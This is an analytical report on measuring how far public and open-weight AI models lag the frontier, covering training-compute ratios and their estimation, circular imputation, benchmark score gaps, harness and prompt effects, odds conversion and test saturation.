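**Better algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency is the gain from methods that need fewer operations for the same result. Kimi K2.5 came out 34 months after the original GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher with little more than a quarter of the compute. Some of that improvement must come from better designs and better training data, although the other causes below contribute too. There is no agreed figure for the yearly gain. If the compute needed for a given score fell threefold a year, the time between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 would reduce the 86-fold gap in their compute to 47-fold. A tenfold yearly gain would reduce it to 24-fold. Closing the gap entirely would require a yearly gain of more than 3,000-fold, which is implausible.

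Post-training, the last stages of training, can raise scores a lot while adding little to the compute count. Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 at the same compute, 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but GLM-4.7 scored 3 points higher less than three months later. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4 points above the May 2025 version of R1, with about 5 per cent more compute. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so neither is strong evidence alone, but the broader trend is better evidence. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Growth in pretraining compute doesn't obviously explain that difference.

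**Distillation.** A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of that model's ability without paying for its training. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. It is unknown how much distillation helped Kimi K2.5. Kimi's total excludes the compute used to train Claude, and the Commission's guidelines wouldn't require including it.

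Besides distilling the leaders' models, followers can learn from them by reading their papers, hearing rumours, or finding out that something is possible. If this saves followers a lot of experiments, they should be able to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 per cent does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given only three companies and wide error bars.

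A model that writes out its reasoning uses more compute on each question, and training compute doesn't include this. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs roughly 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP and a 50,000-token answer about 5 × 10¹⁵. If the longer answer is right more often, the model's score rises while its training compute stays the same. This is one reason Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1, although it does so for some other closed models.

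Public data aren't enough to work out how much each of these causes contributed to the gap between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4. That would require at least Moonshot's training data and the number of tokens each model generated during the tests.

### What the ratio does measure

The compute ratio compares the compute used in a model's final training run with that of the largest known run at the time, which is useful in itself to funders of public computing. Apertus used about 16 times as much compute as BLOOM, but over roughly the same period the largest known run grew about 200-fold, from PaLM to Grok 4. BLOOM therefore used about 15 per cent as much compute as the largest known run of its time, and Apertus just over 1 per cent. Compute grew about 2.4-fold a year from BLOOM to Apertus, against fivefold at the frontier. Two projects in two countries are too few to establish a trend, but the figures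 show how quickly a government would have to increase its computing budget to keep its place relative to the frontier.

The ratio can also rule out a shortage of compute in the final run as the main reason one model scores below another. Apertus, for example, used more training compute than either Qwen3-235B or Kimi K2.5, and came out more than a month after Qwen3-235B. If it scores below them, the more likely reasons are its design, post-training and data. Apertus is not a mixture of experts, so it uses more operations on each token. Its developers also left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, and used languages other than English for about 40 per cent of the pretraining text. These two data choices served aims that many benchmarks don't test.

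## When the frontier's compute is not disclosed

The companies with the largest training runs rarely disclose how large those runs were, so the denominator of a compute ratio is often a guess. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reviews a timeline of leading models up to December 2026 and finds that no company had published the training compute of any of them. Outsiders lacked even a crude estimate for almost every leading model of the past year. The strongest public models at the end of 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, were all released that year.

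### What companies tell the public

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI said the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the GPU count in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but would not discuss the model's size or design. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists the model's parameter count as undisclosed. OpenAI is more forthcoming about results, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score on one reasoning test to a tenth of a per cent.

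Withholding compute figures is normal in the industry. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items. The average was 41, down 17 points in a year, though the researchers had also made several items harder. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists nine items on compute, including the compute of the final run, the total including experiments, the type and number of chips, and the length of the run. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the entire industry opaque on four topics, one of which is training compute. IBM scored 95 overall, so a company can disclose far more, but IBM isn't competing for the largest training run.

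### What the EU requires

Regulators probably know more than the public about a model's training compute. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that covers the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give it to a national authority or the Commission's AI Office on request.

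Little of this reaches outside analysts, because the Act requires the officials to keep it confidential. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but not a compute figure. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing a systemic risk, normally those above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A listing suggests only that a model exceeded that figure, which is a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* mentions that laws in California and New York also provide for private reports.

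Ritchie argues that companies could publish their totals the same day, since they already track them for regulators. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, wants the law to require this. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's post, objects that each company would count FLOP in its own way. His worry is fair, but the Commission's guidelines already define a common count, and even a loosely defined total would be better than the guesses analysts use now. Anthropic began reporting how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but a company-wide breakdown doesn't give a total for any one model.

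### Estimates from size, hardware and cost

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It attributed only one of the totals, for Inflection-2, to a direct report by the developer. It estimated the others from the available evidence.

Epoch AI could use the parameter count and the number of training tokens to estimate the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Closed developers usually withhold both numbers.

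GPT-6 Astra is an example of partial hardware disclosure. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The article also mentions 100,000 server racks, but at 72 GPUs per rack that would be far more hardware than OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates one of these chips at about 2.5 times an H100, or roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision.

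The length of the run and the utilisation are still missing. With 100,000 chips:

| Assumed length | Assumed utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 15% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 days | 25% | 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 180 days | 35% | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The middle row almost equals the estimate for Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier, so outsiders can't tell which of the two runs was larger. Even the last row isn't a firm maximum, because "more than 100,000" could mean many more. The estimate also leaves out post-training. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, written for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports that an OpenAI research vice-president said the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining.

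Training cost is a weaker clue to compute. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-hour in 2024. If a company says a model cost about $30 million to train, that price implies about 15 million H100-hours, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 25 per cent utilisation. But companies tend to say only "tens of millions". With a cost of $20 million to $50 million, a price of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-hour and utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent, the estimate ranges from 4 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also based on a remark about tens of millions of dollars, is nearly as wide, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

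Sometimes a company discloses a model's compute only as a fraction of another model's undisclosed compute. Inflection AI said it had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute for Inflection-2.5. Epoch AI multiplied that fraction by its own estimate for GPT-4 and got 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but listed Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP because it assumed the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

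Outsiders know more about a company's total stock of chips than about any single training run. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024 (384,000 and 506,000). Neither method shows how much compute went into one model, because the same chips also serve users and run experiments.

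### Estimates from benchmark scores

If a developer reveals nothing about size, hardware or cost, an analyst can still work backwards from the model's scores. This is called imputation. Epoch AI does it in four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for the undisclosed model and for several models whose compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute. The curve uses only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because the closed models are probably more efficient than that.
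3. Find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results.

To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of one model, estimated it from the others, and repeated this for each model in turn. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error it lists is for DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. Five of the seven listed estimates are too high. Unusually efficient training will produce that kind of error, since the model scores as well as one trained with more compute. The test may also understate the method's error on closed models, which the method is meant for, because it can only use models with known compute, and most of those are open-weight.

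Epoch AI doesn't apply imputation to reasoning models, because long reasoning raises their scores without a larger training run, so the curve would overestimate their training compute. Better training methods cause a similar error in newer models when the curve is fitted to older ones. For this reason Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, though it believed the model had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Nearly all leading models now reason at length, so imputation no longer works for the models that matter most to a compute ratio. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the compute column is empty for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

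### Confidence labels

Epoch AI labels each estimate. The mid-2025 list has nine "high-precision" models, mostly those with published parameter counts and data. Fourteen are "low-precision", including GPT-4 and most of the models with an imputed or cost-based figure. The other ten are "speculative", and eight of those have no number, only an argument that the training run must have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. For o3, the argument is that OpenAI had enough hardware and probably built o3 on a model at least as good as GPT-4o.

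The 2026 data use the labels "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative". Kimi K2.5 is "Likely", while GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) are both "Speculative". The label seems to describe the whole entry, since GPT-5.5 is "Likely" but has no compute figure. According to Ritchie, Epoch AI's estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30, presumably for the speculative ones. An error that large in either figure could reverse the order of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

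Speculative figures also change. The mid-2025 list put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the 2026 data leave its compute blank. The list also put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, imputed from its scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* contradicts that figure if GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, so Epoch AI has probably raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 since. Anyone who quotes a compute ratio should therefore give the date of the estimate as well as its label.

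### Circular ratios

Imputed compute figures cause trouble when an analyst reports a compute ratio next to a score gap. Suppose the best closed model scores 85 on a test and its developer does not disclose its training compute. Using a curve fitted to other models, the analyst estimates from that score that the model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A public model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 70, as the curve predicts. The analyst writes that the public model is 15 points behind and used a tenth of the compute, and readers conclude that it scored lower because it used less compute.

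But the "tenth" came from the score of 85. If *f* is the curve that turns compute into a predicted score, the analyst has calculated

compute ratio = public model's compute / *f*⁻¹(closed model's score)

The closed model's score is the only information about that model in this formula. If it had scored 80, the imputed compute would have been lower and the ratio less extreme, regardless of how much compute its developer used. The ratio is therefore the score gap in different units, so it isn't additional evidence.

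Circular ratios also hide differences in efficiency. If the closed developer had used better methods to reach 85 with only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the imputed figure would still be 10²⁶, and a fivefold advantage in know-how would be mistaken for one in compute. Ritchie wants the totals published mainly so that people can tell the two apart, because progress that depends on compute is limited by how fast companies can build chip factories and data centres.

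The ratio for Apertus doesn't have this problem, because the estimate for Grok 4 relies on xAI's public statements. Some imputed figures also have outside support. Epoch AI imputed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is roughly consistent with the statement by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's" to train. An analyst should check how the denominator was estimated before using a ratio as evidence alongside a score gap.

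### The largest run that outsiders can estimate

Even a perfect estimate for Grok 4 would leave a selection effect, because the largest known run is only the largest that outsiders could estimate. If a company discloses nothing about its hardware, its runs can't be counted as the largest, whatever their size. Epoch AI's counts of large models cover only publicly announced models with a compute estimate. About half the models are missing from the chart that Ritchie discusses, and most of the missing ones are frontier models. If the existing estimates are sound, adding the missing runs could only raise the ratio's denominator or leave it unchanged, so a trailing model is at least as far behind the frontier as its published ratio implies.

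xAI holds the record partly because it talked about its hardware, although it tied for the lowest score in the Stanford index, at 14 out of 100. Models that scored badly are also easier to miss. Epoch AI searched recent releases from developers known to have enough hardware, along with benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads. A lesser-known developer's huge run with poor results might not have shown up in any of these.

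The record may be out of date. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have grown from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ in September 2026, more than twice the highest figure in the table for GPT-6 Astra. Public data can't show whether growth has slowed, Grok 4 was ahead of the trend, or another company has a bigger run that it hasn't described.

### From an uncertain denominator to a range

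The table shows how Apertus's compute ratio of 1/79, and the 33 months that the growth formula derives from it, would change if the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong. The first two error factors come from the test of imputation. Epoch AI did not use imputation to estimate Grok 4, so these factors are only plausible sizes of error.

| Error in the estimate | Largest run (FLOP) | Compute ratio | Months behind |
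|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1/79 | 33 |
| Factor of 2.2 either way | 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1/36 to 1/175 | 27 to 38 |
| Factor of 5 | 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1/16 to 1/400 | 21 to 45 |
| Factor of 30 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1/2.6 to 1/2,400 | 7 to 58 |

An error in the estimate of the frontier's compute affects the lag in months less than it affects the compute ratio, because the lag depends on the ratio's logarithm. An error of a factor *k* shifts the lag by ln *k* / ln *g* years, where *g* is the yearly growth factor of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold error shifts the lag by 12 months for any model.

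Other evidence rules out most of the last row. At the lower end, even if the figure for Grok 4 is much too high, the largest run by September 2025 was probably no smaller than that of Grok-3, xAI's previous model, which Epoch AI put at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a "high-precision" label. For the upper end, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the monthly capacity of the biggest site in December 2025. Twenty such runs come to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in three months. Apertus came out three months before that calculation, when the biggest site was presumably no larger.

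With these limits, the ratio for Apertus is between 1/73 and 1/200, and by the growth formula, it is 32 to 40 months behind. Allowing for growth of fourfold to sixfold a year widens that range to 29 to 46 months. The limits could be wrong, because a company could train for longer than three months or across several sites, and the estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4 both rely on xAI's statements, so they may share an error. Compared with GPT-5 instead of xAI's models, Apertus would have a ratio of about 1/10 and be about 17 months behind.

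The date method avoids most of this uncertainty. For Apertus, it gives the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which doesn't depend on what companies leave undisclosed now. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would have to be more than three times too high to change that result. An undisclosed run from before GPT-4 could only make the date earlier and the lag longer, so 30 months is close to a minimum. The method is much less useful for a model near the frontier. If a public project trained a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, the model would appear to hold the record, even if several companies had passed that level without disclosing it.

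## Benchmark scores at release, and what a gap in points means

Companies that keep their training compute secret still advertise their test results, so outsiders can often work out a score gap when the compute ratio would be guesswork. On a single benchmark, the score gap is the frontier's score on the day the trailing model came out, minus the trailing model's own score:

score gap = F(*t*) − *s*(*m*)

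In tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent on PortBench and Mythos Preview scored 80.1, a gap of 38.4 points. Among models on general sale, GPT-5.5 led with 78.0, which makes the gap 36.3 points. The standard errors were 4.5 points for GLM-5.2 and 2.5 for Mythos Preview, so the gap between those two has a standard error of √(4.5² + 2.5²), or about 5 points, and its true size is probably between 28 and 48 points.

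### The same test for both models

A score gap measures a difference between two models only if both were run on the same test under the same conditions. Before 2022, many pairs of models had not been run on the same test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which ran 30 models on 42 sets of tasks, found that the average model had previously been tested on only 17.9 per cent of the paper's core tasks, and that some prominent models had no task in common.

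The prompt can change a score by several points. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a Z.ai prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a fixed layout. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. On one competition test, GLM-5.2's score would have dropped from 98.6 to roughly 89–94, and its gap to Mythos Preview would have grown from 1 point to between 6 and 11.

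How the output is marked can matter even more. Le Scao and colleagues had BLOOM translate informal dialogues from English into French, and the model often kept writing after it had finished the translation. It scored 5.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. When the researchers cut off the extra text, the score rose to 37.6.

For tasks with many steps, results also depend on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model, runs its tools and keeps its notes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost, with a second harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

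Many reports compare that 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

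A larger budget can raise scores too. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. CAISI caps the number of tokens a model may use, and says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and budget. Subtracting CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 from a score in a rival's launch announcement therefore wouldn't reliably measure the gap between the two models.

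The models being compared must also have had the same number of attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, BLOOM solved 15.5 per cent with one attempt per problem, 32.2 per cent with ten and 55 per cent with a hundred. OpenAI's Codex-12B, a model specialised in code, solved 28.8 per cent with one attempt. Codex-12B scored higher whenever both had the same number of attempts, but comparing its one-attempt score with BLOOM's ten-attempt score would put BLOOM ahead.

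Base models, which have only had pretraining, should be compared with other base models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, Apertus 70B scored 65.2 as a base model and 69.6 after post-training. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9, and the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B scored 87.5. The gap is 11 points between the base models and 18 between the post-trained ones, but comparing the base Apertus with the post-trained Llama would give 22.

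### Why a point is not a fixed unit

Even under identical conditions, ten points can mean a large difference in ability or a small one. Scores on most tests follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They start at a floor, rise steeply in the middle and flatten out near a ceiling. If *g* is the score from pure guessing, *c* is the highest score the answer key allows, and *p* is the share of questions the model can really solve, then approximately

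*s* = *g* + (*c* − *g*) × *p*

GPQA offers four possible answers to each question, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Apertus scored 30.6 on the main GPQA set after post-training. If it guessed whenever it couldn't solve a question, it could solve about 7.5 per cent of them. Minerva-7B, an Italian model a tenth of its size, scored 27.0, so the two look nearly equal on GPQA. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they were 64 points apart, with Apertus at 77.6 and Minerva at 13.6.

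A very hard test can hide differences between AIs in the same way, even when guessing plays no part. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with the same harness and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and the other four scored zero, though those four may differ greatly in mathematical ability.

Wrong answer keys lower the highest score a model can get. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its mathematics benchmark. The hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the institute corrected 12 of them in June and removed 7. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62 per cent on the old version.

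Converting percentages to odds corrects for the curve's changing steepness. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, *p* / (1 − *p*). A model that solves 80 per cent of tasks has odds of 4, because it succeeds four times for every failure. Doubling the odds raises a score from 50 to 67 per cent, but only from 90 to 95 and from 98 to 99.

Odds can change which of two gaps looks larger, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show:

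| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points | Odds, GLM-5.2 | Odds, GPT-5.5 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 | 0.72 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 2.0 |

GLM-5.2 trails by more points on SWE-Bench Verified than on GPQA-Diamond, but the gap in the odds of success is larger on GPQA-Diamond, where the model makes almost twice as many mistakes as GPT-5.5.

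But odds are unreliable near the ceiling. If 3 per cent of GPQA-Diamond's official answers were wrong, the corrected odds ratio would be about 4 instead of 2. The standard error of the 4.1-point gap is 2.5 points, so the gap could also be mostly chance. A model that scores 100 per cent has infinite odds. It is sensible to report the gap in points alongside both scores, and to use odds only when neither score is close to the floor or the ceiling.

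### Saturated tests

CAISI's July 2026 assessment has GLM-5.2 level with the leaders on some tests and far behind on others.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2's gap to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
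| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 | −2.8 |

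CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers might get weaker results on some tasks, especially cyber ones.

The three mathematics tests use problems from competitions for school students. All five models solve nearly all of them, and the small differences are within the margins of error. Similar scores on these tests don't mean the models are equally good at mathematics. In First Proof's October test of ten research problems, Astra solved seven, while a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, though it cost about $2,000 to run. With only ten problems, that system's true success rate could be as high as about 26 per cent, which is still far below Astra's score. The result shows how wide a gap in mathematics can be when the problems are hard enough, but it doesn't measure GLM-5.2, because these models are newer than the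 ones CAISI tested.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a test as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the test seems to allow. If the top models are tied well below that limit, the test is only stagnant, and better models may separate again. To measure this, they compare the spread of the five best scores with its expected error:

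*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*, and saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and *SE* is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. For the five models in CAISI's table, it is 0.95 on PUMaC, 0.85 on OTIS AIME and 0.14 on SWE-Bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of 0.7 or above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied reached that level.

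That count depends on a debatable choice to calculate the error as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*, so that very large tests don't dominate. SWE-Bench Verified's 489 problems, for example, count as 22. With the full number of questions, the index for OTIS AIME falls from 0.85 to 0.41, and only 18 per cent of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changes, so the method is better at showing which tests are more saturated than at counting how many are saturated.

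Including saturated tests in an average makes the gap between two models look smaller. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by an average of 24.7 points on the first five tests in CAISI's table. Adding GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests reduces the average gap to 13.9 points.

The same arithmetic can create a false trend. Suppose a closed model leads an open-weight one by 20 points on each of four tests. A year later, both companies' new models score 98 on three of the tests, and the lead on the fourth has grown to 40 points. The average gap has halved to 10 points, even though the gap has doubled on the only test that can still measure it. CAISI avoids a plain average by using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty.

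When the top models score close together on a benchmark, it can be hard to tell in advance whether the benchmark is saturated or progress has only stalled. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, May 2026) collected scores, mostly reported by developers, for 34 models released up to March 2026. The five models that scored best on SWE-Bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other on that test, but the same five were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA-Diamond and 26.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Amin suggests dividing the spread on an old test by the spread on a newer one, and changing tests when the result drops below 0.2. Dividing the SWE-Bench Verified spread by the GPQA-Diamond spread gives 0.14.

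This evidence is weaker than it looks because Amin picked the five models by their SWE-Bench scores, so those scores were bound to be close together. The plateau also ended within weeks, when Opus 4.7 came out in April and scored 87.6 per cent, almost 7 points above the March record. An analyst who dropped SWE-Bench Verified in March because it was stagnant would have missed a real change at the frontier.

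### How long a test stays useful

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent by OpenAI's account, which probably means it solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Astra had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The June corrections to the answer key may account for a little of the rise, but not for most of it.

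ARC-AGI-3 was saturated even faster, but only with the second harness. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent at its launch in March 2026, and six months later Astra scored 99.9 per cent with that harness. With the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which leaves plenty of room to separate models. Scores on ExploitBench rose faster still. The highest score in CAISI's July table was 57.2 per cent, and in September OpenAI reported 100 per cent for Astra, though CAISI had used its own version of the test and the conditions may have differed.

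Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't seem to reduce saturation much. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and held-out benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were held out, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. They did find that tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because their formula gives a larger test a smaller error and so a lower saturation index.

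Because tests become outdated so quickly, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history of language models. They divide that history into three eras and give each its own tests. The tests for early scaling, up to 2024, include GSM8K and HumanEval. Those for the reasoning era that followed include harder competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. Those for the current era of agents cover long tasks in programming, web research and office work. Within each era, they set the best result to 100, scale the other scores to match, and average the tests with equal weight.

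By this method, Llama 2 70B trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8 points at the start of the first era, and DeepSeek R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 12.1 points at the start of the second. In each era, open-weight models later caught up with the closed model that had started it.

There is a strong case for using separate test sets, because GSM8K could no longer distinguish today's leading models and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on the agent tests. But the method makes it hard to compare gaps between eras. If the best model on a test scores 50 per cent and another scores 40, rescaling turns the 10-point gap into 20, whereas a gap between 100 and 90 stays at 10. The fall from 35.8 to 12.1 therefore reflects changes in both the models and the tests.

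Cloutier and colleagues also chose their tests partly by what they call "personal taste". They found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their current set, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can train for public tests.

### What BLOOM and Apertus scored

The BLOOM and Apertus papers mostly compare their models with other open ones, so they give only a partial view of the distance to the frontier.

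| Model and test | Score | Models in the same comparison | Earlier closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, HumanEval, one attempt | 15.5 | GPT-NeoX 20B 15.4; Codex-12B 28.8 | Codex-679M, 16.2 (2021) |
| BLOOM, English tests in HELM | no single figure | OPT and several closed models, ahead | GPT-3 (2020), about level |
| Apertus 70B base, MMLU | 65.2 | OLMo 2 32B 71.9; Llama 3.1 70B 75.9; Qwen2.5 72B 83.3 | none in the comparison |
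| Apertus 70B post-trained, GSM8K | 77.6 | OLMo 2 32B 88.2; Llama 3.3 70B 94.8 | none in the comparison |
| Apertus 70B post-trained, HumanEval, ten attempts | 73.0 | OLMo 2 32B 69.0; Llama 3.3 70B 95.8 | none in the comparison |
| Apertus 70B post-trained, SwitzerlandQA | 67.2 | OLMo 2 32B 62.2; Llama 3.3 70B 74.3 | none in the comparison |

On HumanEval, BLOOM was at least 13 points behind the frontier. A year earlier, OpenAI's Codex-679M had scored slightly higher than BLOOM with about 1/260 of its parameters. That difference reflects specialisation more than general ability, because OpenAI had trained the Codex models further on code, while code made up only about 11 per cent of BLOOM's training text.

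Le Scao and colleagues report results from a broader comparison, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). On English tasks, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the first version of GPT-3 and less accurate than newer closed models. That is about what its training compute would suggest, since BLOOM used only a quarter more than GPT-3. But much of BLOOM's purpose was to work in other languages, which English-only tests don't measure. In translation, it came close to Amazon's AlexaTM from Arabic into English (40.3 against 41.8 BLEU) and was further behind from English into French (45.0 against 50.7). AlexaTM was given 32 worked examples in each case and BLOOM only one, so the comparison probably understates BLOOM's ability.

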